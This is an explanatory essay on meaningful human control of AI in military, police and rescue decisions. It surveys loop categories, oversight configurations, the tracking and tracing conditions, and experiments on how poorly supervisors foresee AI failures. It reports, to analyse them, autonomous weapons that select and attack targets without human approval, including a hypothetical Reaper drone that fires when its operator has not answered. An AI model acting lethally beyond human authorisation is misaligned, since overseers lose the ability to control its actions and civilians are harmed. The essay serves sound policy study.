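# Meaningful human control of AI in military and security decisions: who controls whom

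## Who controls what in a security mission

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should keep enough control over a weapon or another AI system to guide what it does and to answer for the results. The principle emerged from debates about weapons that choose their own targets, and it now comes up wherever governments, companies or public services hand consequential decisions to software. Making control meaningful is difficult because a person at the console can have full authority to stop the system and still lack the time or information to use that authority well.

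The debate about human control of AI now extends beyond the military. *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023), an opinion paper by Swiss researchers in ethics, law and defence technology, treats military operations, law enforcement, emergency response and rescue as a single field, called security. A security decision is any decision made in this field, often under time pressure and with lives at stake. An artillery officer makes such decisions, and so does a fire chief who weighs the danger to a crew against the chance of reaching a survivor. When someone dies in combat, in a police operation or in a rescue, other people need to know whether the death was legitimate and who was responsible, and they may want to punish someone. Christen and colleagues call this the "moral nature" of security decisions, and it is the main reason they think responsibility should stay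 with humans.

### The systems, and why security forces want them

In their usage, an AI technology is a single function, such as a machine-learning model that recognises objects. An AI system combines several such functions for a job in a particular setting. A rescue robot, for example, uses one model to recognise objects and others to move about. An "AI decision" is any conclusion of such a system that has consequences in the real world, whether or not the machine deliberates.

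A decision-support system supplies information, options or recommendations to a person who formally decides. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that armed forces use this software long before anyone fires, to plan attacks, assess their effects and anticipate harm. An autonomous weapon system, as the ICRC (2026) and many states roughly define it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The weapon's appearance is irrelevant. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), from the Turkish news outlet Anews, explains that a drone that a pilot steers and fires from a distant base does not meet the definition, while a weapon without any AI can. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which target it will hit, or exactly when and where.

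Security forces have practical reasons for wanting such systems. Their staff often make decisions under stress, with too little information or far more than they can process in time. Autonomy can also cut costs and personnel, let a small force operate many cheap machines, and reduce dependence on communication links, which an enemy can jam.

The aim of keeping staff out of danger perhaps has the clearest support. Christen and colleagues point to bomb-disposal robots, which reduced loss of life in the US Army in Iraq and Afghanistan. The pressure is much greater in Ukraine, where one brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Human vs. Machine*. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that the country needs to remove drone operators from the battlefield. Speed is the other main attraction. US Central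 Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 operation against Iran, a pace that Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* attributes in part to AI-assisted systems. The figure does not measure how well the targets were chosen.

The deep neural networks behind many of these systems can give very precise results, but nobody can be sure of understanding how the networks reach them. The faster and more capable the system, the less a supervisor may understand what it is doing.

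### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe the human role by reference to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and acting.

When a human is *in the loop*, the system advises or proposes, and nothing happens until a person decides. The UK Ministry of Defence described a simple case in a 2011 doctrine note, which the British campaign group Article 36 quotes in *Killer Robots* (2013). In it, an unmanned aircraft searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack.

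With a human *on the loop*, the system decides and acts unless a supervising person vetoes it. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, imagines how this might go wrong in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and sends its operator a request to authorise a strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. With one second left and no approval or rejection from the operator, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. The request makes the operator appear to be in the loop, but the operator is only on the loop because the drone can fire without an answer.

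With a human *out of the loop*, the system selects and attacks targets with no human authorisation, supervision or intervention. A drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026 seems to have worked this way. It carried an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, Homeland Security News Wire reports, and Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. They inferred this from the hardware, and the inference is fairly strong if the antenna really was missing, because an operator cannot call back a drone that cannot receive a signal. Weapons of this general type are older than the present wave of AI. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, names two: the Harpy, a munition that loiters over a wide area, and a type of sea mine that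 releases a torpedo. Neither needs a human to approve the specific target.

These categories are technically close. The British doctrine note described the difference between the aircraft that reports to a supervisor and one that fires on its own sensors as "only a small technical step". The categories also describe only whether the system needs a person's consent before it acts. Two operators can both be in the loop even if one has an hour and a full intelligence file and the other has ten seconds and a coloured box on a screen.

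### Four configurations

Christen and colleagues instead split a mission into two levels. At the oversight level, a commander defines and chooses options that could plausibly achieve the mission. At the operative level, a person or system carries out the tasks. In their example, a drone maps a disaster area. Its speed, height and flying time are operative matters, but the decision to map the area again to raise the chance of finding victims belongs to oversight. Either a human or an AI system can fill each level, which gives four configurations.

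| Configuration | Oversight level | Operative level | How control works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Human | Human | Chain of command |
| B | Human | AI | The AI decides first and a person may overrule it |
| C | AI | Human | A person decides first and the AI may warn or veto |
| D | AI | AI | AI systems control other AI systems |

Configuration A is the traditional army unit or fire brigade. It is usually clear who held which powers, and when a soldier commits a war crime, the law can distinguish a commander's misuse of authority from the soldier's own failure. Nearly all discussion of meaningful human control concerns configuration B, in which a human supervises AI. Configuration C, in which AI checks a human, is the group's own proposal. They set aside configuration D, which seemed a distant possibility in 2023. They acknowledge that real missions are messier than any of the four and may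 have several layers of command.

The scheme applies to specific tasks within a mission. It leaves out how engineers built the system, which data they trained it on, and the decision to use an AI system for the mission at all. Christen and colleagues still think these choices matter. They argue that talk of "fully autonomous" machines is beside the point because people design, train, audit and deploy every AI system. Ten years earlier, Article 36 had accepted much the same premise, that somebody will always set some parameters for a weapon's mission, but wrote that this alone is clearly not enough control.

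Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the Reaper's operator had meaningful control. Before the operator saw anything, a campaign planner had brought the drone into the area and authorised it to strike in remote places, and developers had set the limits of its behaviour. Someone also chose how the display would present information. Trabucco suggests, without reporting an experiment, that an operator who reads that a target is 95 percent likely to be an enemy may respond differently from one who reads that there is a one-in-twenty chance that it is not. An article in Just Security similarly treats control as a series of judgements that designers, commanders and operators make over a system's whole life.

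This is a fair criticism of anyone who would use the four configurations to decide whether a system should go to war at all, because the configurations cannot settle that. They do isolate a problem that remains even when the engineers and planners have done their work well. A person and an AI system can both answer the same question, and one of the answers has to take precedence.

### The drone and the stadium

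Christen and colleagues work through the problem with an example from an experiment that two of them contributed to. A drone is flying towards a sports stadium. The defenders suspect that it carries a bomb, which would cause many casualties if it reached the stadium. They can take the drone down with their own drones, which have net guns. But it is already over a populated area, and the bomb will probably explode on impact, so people may die wherever they bring it down.

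In configuration B, an AI system tracks the attacking drone and predicts its path. It uses this prediction, the positions of the defending drones and the population density below to calculate crash zones where it expects little collateral damage, then selects one. The human operator becomes involved only after this selection. The operator receives the list of acceptable crash sites and the system's choice, and can confirm that choice or veto it and choose another site.

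The AI decides first and the operator formally has the last word, but Christen and colleagues expect that in practice the AI's decision will tend to prevail over the operator's judgement.

The example does not fit Christen and colleagues' own scheme neatly. An operator who has to "confirm" a crash site sounds like a human in the loop. But when they imagine a bad choice of site, the strike goes ahead if the supervisor fails to intervene, which puts the supervisor on the loop. The scheme also reserves the choice of options for the oversight level, yet here the system on the operative level picks the site and the overseer reviews the pick. The order in which the two decide is a better guide to who is making the decision than formal rank, and Christen and colleagues name this sequence as the main difference between B and C.

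Configuration C reverses this arrangement. The AI system still predicts the flight path and displays possible crash sites, but it doesn't recommend one, and the operator chooses. The system intervenes if it detects signs that stress is causing the operator to make mistakes, or if the choice is clearly wrong. The sensors and maps can stay the same, but the operator has to work out an answer before seeing the machine's, which in the group's view ties the moral choice more closely to the person who will be held accountable for it.

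### Where the phrase came from

Both versions of the stadium example involve a human, so a promise of "human control" would cover both. It would also cover an operator who confirmed every crash site without looking. Campaigners added the word "meaningful" to address promises this broad.

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems "will always be under human control". The group Article 36 compared this with a doctrine note in which the Ministry of Defence held that an aircraft firing on the basis of its own sensors could be entirely legal if its controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. The group concluded that the minister's commitment needed to be more specific. In an April 2013 paper, it called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and asked for adequate information, a positive human action to start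 each attack, and accountability for the outcome.

UNIDIR credits Article 36 with coining the term "meaningful human control". Christen and colleagues instead trace it to the UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. But the term seems to predate those talks, since the treaty's meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, where many states welcomed the concept and others asked for further work on it, took place in May 2014. The talks did make it a diplomatic term, and they continue. Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that in November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, which may or may not be binding.

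The clearest account of the reasoning behind the phrase is *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing for the 2016 round of those talks. Roff and Moyes start from the premise that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. They add that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, without any clear awareness of the situation, is not exercising control in a substantive sense. Moyes was managing partner of Article 36, so this is close to an authorised account. They also acknowledge that "meaningful" is mainly a placeholder for a definition that governments still have to agree on.

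The idea moved from weapons into general AI policy. Christen and colleagues trace it through principles from Google, IBM, Intel, the engineering association IEEE, the European Union and the OECD. It became somewhat less precise as it spread. Article 36 had wanted control over individual attacks, but by 2014 UNIDIR was already warning that people used the phrase without specifying what the control was over.

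The stadium operator's case therefore raises two questions about who controls whom. The first is whether a person who is allowed to veto the crash site really controls the system, or whether the system's speed and ready-made answer largely determine what the person will do. The second is whether, if this supervision proves weak, the operator should choose the site and the AI system should check the choice.

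## What makes human control meaningful

The stadium operator may veto the system's choice of crash site, but whether the veto amounts to control depends on checkable conditions. Writers have proposed several sets of these conditions. Some cover only the person at the console, while others cover the whole chain of people and machines behind the decision and can lead to the opposite verdict on the same case.

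### What the operator needs

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, illustrate empty control with a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button every time a light bulb goes on, without knowing what the target is or why it is being attacked. At the opposite extreme is a soldier who kills with a sword or bare hands. Most modern weapons fall in between. A fighter pilot may have seconds to decide whether to shoot at an aircraft too distant to see, with only sensor data to go on, and a computer then steers the missile. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control because the pilot combines the data with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful.

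They draw three components of meaningful human control from such cases. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions. The second is that operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. The third is that the military has designed and tested the weapon, and trained its users, well enough for them to control it.

In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control asked that human control include "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of aborting the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked such awareness since the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown stone. Their reply is fair for stones but weaker for a munition that searches an area for hours, since much can change there in that time.

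Roff and Moyes call for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user about the aim, the machine and the setting, timely human action with the potential for timely intervention, and accountability to some standard. But "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention may come from another system, so this requirement is weaker than it seems. Ekelhof (2019) and Eklund (2020) later reviewed the definitions and found much the same elements, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). The agreement shows what people in the debate think control requires, but it isn't evidence that operators who have these things catch a system's mistakes.

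An inspector could establish the facts that determine whether the stadium operator in configuration B is closer to the pilot or to the watcher of the light bulb. These include how many seconds pass between the screen showing the system's choice and the last moment a net can still reach the drone, whether the screen explains why the software ruled out the other sites, and whether the operator has seen the flight-path prediction fail in training. None of these writers says how many seconds are enough. Horowitz and Scharre come closest to a threshold, since for them "enough" information is whatever the operator needs to judge whether the action is lawful.

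### Tracking and tracing

An operator could have enough time, proper training and a clear screen, and still be using software that responds to the wrong features of the world. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops an account of control that covers this case. It builds on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 theory of moral responsibility.

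Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, for example in the brain. On their account, a responsible person needs "guidance control", which has two parts. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that strong reasons to act otherwise would lead the person to do so in a good range of cases. An agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help, but cannot go outside, lacks this. Second, the process must be the person's own. Someone acting after brainwashing may respond well to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. But a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted the coin toss as their method, so they can't blame the coin for the result.

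Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of this process. They argue that if people act through sensors, software and colleagues, the whole arrangement has to respond to reasons (*tracking*) and somebody has to be responsible for it (*tracing*).

Tracking means that the system demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices separate the people from the effect. To say what "responds" means, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P stand for "there are people in this crash zone". The system tracks P if both of the following hold:

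- If P were false, the system would not report people there.
- If P were true, the system would report them.

These are claims about situations that may never have arisen, so a good record does not prove them. The system must also track the reasons of the people behind it. If a change in the facts gives them reason to change the plan, the system's behaviour must change too.

Their best illustration is an image classifier that seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies without error. It was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The crash-zone software could go wrong in the same way. If it takes population density from the census, it will pick nearly empty ground on most evenings, but it would also pick the car park on the day of a street market, because nobody lives there. The defenders need to know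 where people are standing, which the census doesn't record. Engineers can test for this in simulation by changing one morally relevant fact at a time and checking whether the software's choice changes too. No real system will pass every time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone has to set a threshold. They also point out that changing the surroundings can help. A self-driving car that handles cyclists badly can remain under control on a road that has none, and the stadium's defenders could close a field before the match and keep it empty.

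Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them accountable for its effects. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving well when the crash comes, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. The same person must meet both halves of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The result is a responsibility gap, because no one both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

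On this account, a system can be under meaningful human control even if no one approves each strike. Suppose the defending drones act alone once the match begins. Their software receives live data on where crowds are, engineers have tested it on difficult cases, and the police commander who switched it on knows when it fails and accepts responsibility for any death. The system then meets both the tracking and tracing conditions. Suppose instead that an operator must press "confirm", but the software has no live data and the commander does not know when it fails. A human causes the strike, but the software tracks the wrong thing and nobody is in a position to know it.

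Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven presented the first arrangement as possible but doubted that the weapons of their day achieved it. They thought that a robot starting attacks unsupervised on a changing battlefield would fail the tracking condition. They also doubted that commanders could meet the tracing condition, and cited a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to assess before each deployment. The list includes the weapon's ability to comply with the law in that place and the enemy's chances of tampering with its software.

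They say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly guilty. This fits the purpose of grounding responsibility, but it fits less well with a definition of tracking in terms of *moral* reasons. It also means that a system can do terrible things while under meaningful human control.

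### Properties to build in

An engineer can't build "responsiveness to moral reasons" directly. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, including van den Hoven, tried to turn tracking and tracing into properties a design team could work on.

They start by asking designers to write down a *moral operational design domain*. Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated vehicle can function, and designers would also specify where a system ought to function. For example, a net drone may be able to bring down its target above a hospital, but the designers would specify that it should not.

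Humans and machines also need compatible representations of the task and of each other. At the stadium, the most dangerous mismatch would be over what the operator's silence means. If the operator believes the software waits for confirmation, but it actually proceeds unless vetoed, an operator who pauses to think unknowingly approves a strike.

The third property is a rule of proportion, which they take from Flemisch and colleagues:

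ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should not have authority over what they cannot control, or responsibility beyond their authority. An operator who has a formal veto but only three seconds to use it has more authority than ability. An inquiry that blamed this operator for a crash would also be holding them responsible for something they had too little ability to prevent.

Finally, there should be explicit links between what the system does and what people decided. Anyone making a decision with moral weight should know at the time that it has such weight. Investigators should later be able to find the decisions behind any outcome, including the software's setting for acceptable risk to people on the ground. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this requirement is stricter than the original tracing condition, which a system could meet without leaving any records.

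The group arrived at these properties by brainstorming across disciplines and illustrated them with imagined cases of automated driving and hiring. They did not test whether systems with these properties are easier to control. They consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, and each a matter of degree. How much of each is enough remains an open question, but one can still use the rule of proportion to show that an arrangement is unfair to its operator.

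### What the human is there to do

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic thinks most of this discussion skips the question of why we want a human involved. In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023), Davidovic distinguishes five reasons and argues that each calls for a different arrangement. The last column below applies these reasons to the stadium.

| Purpose | Where the human belongs | At the stadium |
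|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Wherever testing shows that a human improves results | Keep the veto only if operators' vetoes save lives |
| Responsibility and accountability | At any clearly assigned point in the system's life | Name a responsible commander before the match |
| Morality and dignity | At the last link before the harm | A person chooses the crash site |
| Democratic engagement and consent | Among the people affected | Residents under the flight path can challenge the choice of zones |
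| Institutional stability | Wherever a human presence sustains trust | A visible operator, even one who adds no safety |

These purposes can conflict. If trials found that tired operators mostly vetoed good sites, removing the veto would improve safety, but dignity would still be a reason to keep a person in charge of the choice. The purpose in the last row is uncomfortable because the person with the light bulb could serve it well. Davidovic says it sometimes drives the demand for human control, but does not endorse it as a good reason.

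In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) insist that the human fill three roles together, which correspond roughly to the first three rows. As a *fail-safe actor*, the human prevents a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. Machines err differently from people. Image-recognition systems, for example, have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, so a weapon with a better average record than soldiers could still make mistakes that any soldier would catch. As an *accountability attractor*, the human has enough knowledge and control for a court to assign criminal responsibility. As a *moral agency enactor*, the human ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives.

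The philosopher Susanne Burri (not the Burri who wrote with Christen) disputes the need for the last two. On responsibility, she argues that a conscientious commander will use an autonomous weapon only where it can recognise sufficient conditions for a permissible attack, and is to blame for using it elsewhere. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that the commander would have to predict how the weapon will behave, and that in a cluttered, fast-changing battle nobody can be confident that the situation matches the one the commander has in mind. On dignity, Burri compares the machine to a lion, which shows its prey no disrespect. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that deciding whether to take a life involves more than verifying that a target is legitimate. Their answer on responsibility seems the stronger, since it rests on a claim that can be investigated. Their reply on dignity will persuade mainly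 those who already think that a human must make the decision to kill.

Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey to put the roles into practice. At level 1 a human selects the target and starts the attack. At level 2 a program suggests targets and a human chooses among them. At level 3 the program selects the target and a human must approve it before the attack. At level 4 the program selects and attacks while a human supervises and can intervene ("on the loop"), and at level 5 it does so without human supervision ("out of the loop"). They rule out level 5 and would make levels 1 and 2 the default for every weapon, letting states agree on exceptions. Defensive systems that fire only at objects could run at level 4, provided their surroundings are well structured.

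The stadium's net drones fire only at an object, but they would not qualify for level 4 because the object falls on a populated area. If the rules for war carried over to police work, the default would apply and the operator would have to choose a site from a set of options. Configuration C begins this way, but no level on the scale includes a machine that may then veto the human.

### The charge of vagueness

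Critics say the phrase "meaningful human control" is too vague to regulate anything. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition it could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase that only appears to solve a problem. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook calls the standard useless and potentially harmful unless refined, and proposes his own three-factor test. The vagueness also hides a legal disagreement among supporters. Some see meaningful human control as a way to ensure that weapons comply with the existing laws of war, while others see it as an additional requirement, so a weapon that fully complied with those laws could still be illegal.

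Roff and Moyes, who treat "meaningful" as a placeholder, reply that where to draw the line between meaningful and inadequate control is a political choice. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that negotiators would otherwise have to define an "autonomous" weapon, which would be worse. The UK defence ministry's definition required a machine to understand higher-level intent, which no existing weapon does, while the American definition arguably covers landmines.

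The objection succeeds against the phrase "meaningful human control" on its own. It is much weaker against the detailed accounts, since an inspector could establish whether the crash-zone software responds to a street market or how long an operator has to decide. Which purpose takes priority and how much reliability is enough remain open questions. People can settle them politically and still produce a usable rule, but a government that adopts the phrase without settling them has committed itself to very little.

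### When the reasons run out

Tracking also has a harder problem, which better definitions would not solve. It assumes that a system can identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the balance. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the balance often does not determine what to do. Reasons can rule out some options and still leave several. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would decide the matter, and for most people it would not.

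Such a choice could easily arise in the stadium case. Suppose one site is a house where two people are almost certainly at home, and another is a road where the wreck would probably hit nobody but might hit a bus. The expected number of deaths could be the same at both. Reasonable people differ on whether it is worse to concentrate a danger on two people or to spread a smaller risk over forty, and more computing power would not settle the question.

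Even if a system is confined to good reasons, or to a moral operational design domain, those reasons may still not determine which option is best. Another proposal ranks reasons on a scale, so that an automated car would follow its driver's immediate wish to steer unless that conflicted with a more general reason such as safety. Kozlovski objects that scoring reasons needs a common unit, which may not exist. In Kozlovski's example, an officer is deciding how to deal with mutinous soldiers. Justice, deterrence and reconciliation all matter, and a formula that calculated the ideal response would only hide the officer's discretion.

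The tracing condition is also harder to meet. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B. The doctor can report that A's age counted in A's favour, but other facts favoured B. The doctor therefore can't explain why the system ranked A above B, and didn't make the value judgement that decided between them.

Kozlovski sketches three possible responses. The system could detect such cases and hand them to a person. Designers could deliberately build in a method for settling them, perhaps by fixing one precise meaning for a vague standard. Or theorists could base control on something other than reasons. If such cases are very common, handing them over would make a system nearly useless. Kozlovski argues from examples and leaves the question of how common they are to later research.

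The argument probably weakens tracking less than it first appears to. Software that reliably avoids the clearly worse crash sites still responds to the reasons that do rule some options out, and Kozlovski concedes that this may be enough for assigning blame. The problem is that if the software makes the final choice between the house and the road, it uses a weighting that a programmer entered, perhaps without noticing that it was a moral decision.

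### Orders given in advance

People set that weighting, choose the defences, map the permitted zones and decide to switch the system on long before the drone appears. Some writers conclude that people exercise control mostly at this stage. Roorda, whose argument Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, holds that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep sufficient control even if no human takes part in the attack. The Dutch government has defended a similar view.

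Hepworth and colleagues would replace "control" with "command". Their model, *meaningful human command*, comes from mission command, in which a commander states an operation's purpose, limits and desired result, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. A machine would have the same freedom to act within a commander's intent. They credit the term to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who used it more specifically. Devitt proposed advance control directives, modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander would approve bounded actions for a range of scenarios, and the machine would carry out whichever applied.

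A directive for the stadium might require the system to intercept any drone that crosses a certain line, to bring it down in the river if possible and never over the hospital, and to call the commander if no permitted zone is within reach. The defence then keeps working if an attacker jams the radio link, and it does not depend on anyone deciding within three seconds. The commander can consider the house and the road in advance, without time pressure, and the signature on the directive shows who made the choice.

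But the commander has to anticipate the evening's conditions. If a rowing club is on the river that night and the software has no data on boats, it will follow the directive and send the wreck into them. A human subordinate would probably notice that the order no longer served its purpose. Hepworth and colleagues reproduce an assessment by Bunker (2020) which finds that, among the principles of mission command, mutual trust does not apply to machines, and shared understanding, the commander's intent and disciplined initiative apply only in part. These principles let a commander rely on a subordinate when the plan no longer fits the facts.

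Like Christen and colleagues, they stress that people decide to deploy every such system, so a chain of human responsibility always exists. That is true, but tracing requires more, because the programmers and commanders who each lacked half of the necessary understanding were also part of such a chain.

Roff and Moyes argue that the law requires a human to exercise judgement on each attack, at the tactical level, and that a general order from a higher commander cannot substitute for it. They infer this from the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which places the duty of precaution on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". They concede that the law doesn't say how large or how long a single attack may be, and they fear that autonomous weapons will broaden the meaning of "attack" until one human judgement covers a whole campaign.

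Amoroso and Tamburrini accept control in advance only within very tight limits of place and time. They accept a salvo of missiles that divide a specific line of tanks among themselves, because the person who fired them chose those tanks. They reject the British Brimstone missile in the mode where it searches a designated area for its own targets. The Royal Air Force found that an earlier version, which worked only in this mode, was incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and had the missile modified so that a human could select the target with a laser. The Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, long enough for an enemy to move a radar next to a school. How much a commander can safely decide in advance therefore depends on how well the commander can predict what the machine will do when conditions change.

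## Whether people can foresee an AI system's errors

A commander who gives orders in advance and an operator with a veto both have to predict how the machine will behave. The stadium operator's veto saves lives only if the operator blocks the bad crash sites and allows the good ones. Extra seconds help only if the operator can use them to tell good sites from bad.

Predictability is how well a person can foresee whether a system will succeed or fail at a task. It is different from accuracy. Two net drones might each miss one time in ten, but if one misses only in high wind, its supervisor can ground it on windy days. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails less often but unpredictably.

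Predictability also differs from explainability, which concerns how a system works. The supervisor who grounds the drone in high wind may be relying only on its record, without knowing why wind affects it. An engineer may understand the guidance software in general but still not know whether tonight's flight will go wrong.

### The lunar lander experiment

In *Human control redressed* (2023), Kandul, Micheli and colleagues compared how well people predict an AI system with how well they predict another person. Three of the researchers, including Christen, also wrote the paper that proposes having AI check the human.

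The team recruited 119 students, who first played 30 rounds of a video game called lunar lander. The player fires a spaceship's engines to land the ship between two flags before time runs out. Most of the students never landed, and the average success rate was 10.5 percent.

The students then watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a trained human operator, matched so that the AI and the operator succeeded equally often. Each recording stopped after 50 to 75 percent of the flight, and the student guessed whether the ship would land safely. A correct guess earned eight Swiss francs if the team later drew that landing for payment. One group knew whether a person or an AI was flying and the other did not. The students did not learn whether a guess was right before making the next one.

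| Correct predictions | AI succeeded | AI failed | Human succeeded | Human failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator disclosed | 61.6% | 54.2% | 69.8% | 65.9% |
| Operator hidden | 58.6% | 57.5% | 65.6% | 66.2% |

Christen and colleagues report that students predicted the human's landings about ten percentage points more accurately than the AI's, and took longer over the AI's. The students did better than a coin toss in every condition, but 60 percent of the landings were successes, so a student who always answered "success" would have scored slightly higher on the AI's landings than the students did. That student would also have missed every failure, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether someone can supervise. When students knew they were watching an AI, they correctly predicted only 54.2 percent of its failures.

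They did not notice the gap, and when asked how many predictions they had got right, they gave about the same number for the AI as for the human. Better players predicted no more accurately than others, but they thought they did. Players whose landing rate was ten points higher estimated their own prediction accuracy about two points higher. Teaching supervisors to do the task themselves might therefore make them more confident without making them better at supervision. This is only a correlation, though, and few people in the group could land at all.

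Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to how the AI flew. People usually try to steady the ship above the pad and then descend. The AI, which had learned by playing many games, tended to fly outside the flags and then slide along the ground to the centre. People who have learned from their own attempts probably think a ship outside the flags is in trouble. Hiding the operator's identity made no significant difference, so the label "AI" was probably not the cause. But the team did not vary the flight path separately, so some other feature of the AI's flying could be responsible.

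### What a supervisor's vetoes would achieve

Suppose an AI system would fail in 100 of 1,000 missions, and its supervisor steps in whenever failure seems likely. If the supervisor predicted as well as the students who knew they were watching an AI, they would catch about 54 of the 100 failures. They would also wrongly expect failure in 38.4 percent of the 900 missions that would have succeeded, and so interrupt about 346 of them.

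In total, the supervisor intervenes 400 times, and roughly one in seven of those interventions stops a real failure. Choosing 400 missions at random would catch 40 failures, 14 fewer than the supervisor catches by judgment. With the students' rates for a human operator, the supervisor would catch 66 failures and interrupt 272 sound missions.

More generally, if *f* is the system's failure rate, *d* the share of failures the supervisor foresees and *s* the share of successes they foresee, the share of interventions that stop a real failure is:

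*fd* / (*fd* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*))

If the system improves until it fails in only 10 of 1,000 missions, and the supervisor is no better or worse at spotting failures, the supervisor catches about five failures and interrupts about 380 sound missions. The share of interruptions that stop a real failure falls from about 14 percent to 1.4 percent.

At the higher failure rate, the veto is worthwhile if preventing one failure matters more than avoiding about six needless interruptions. It clearly does if an interruption means a short delay and a failure means a death. At the stadium, however, an interruption may mean moving the wreck from a good site to one the operator picked in a few seconds.

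The calculation assumes that the game's rates apply to real missions, and they may well not. In the game, 40 percent of landings failed and both kinds of wrong guess carried the same penalty. A supervisor who knew that failures were rare would probably step in less often, and so interrupt fewer sound missions but miss more failures. One who feared a catastrophe might step in more often.

The participants were also students with no professional experience of the task, and the AI was a small reinforcement-learning agent of an older type than today's large models. Perhaps most importantly, they never saw how the AI's flights ended, so they couldn't learn how it tended to behave. An air-defence officer who had watched the same system for a year might do much better. The experiment shows that a person can supervise an AI badly without realising it, but it doesn't show how badly professionals do.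 Kandul and colleagues do not conclude that people should replace AI systems, which often outperform people. Christen and colleagues see the result as a reason to let the human decide first.

### Expecting a machine to fail like a person

People also seem to misjudge where language models will fail. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82 percent of them, compared with 67 percent for people, but its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants who could earn money by predicting its answers still expected it to fail on the problems that people find hard. This effect was about half as strong as when participants predicted another person's answers, so they made some allowance for the difference between ChatGPT and people, but too little.

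In a second experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and learned the result each time. The best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. Only 55 percent of participants settled on this policy when the AI had a name and appeared to type out its answers, compared with 73 percent when Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a plain black box. A friendly interface may therefore make a supervisor worse at judging when to step in.

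*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a similar error with the later model GPT-4o. Participants' predictions of its choices were closer to what people choose than to what the model chose. A stadium operator who likewise expected the software to behave as a person would might watch it closely in fog and relax on a clear evening, even though the software that relied on the census would make mistakes on the clear evening of the street market.

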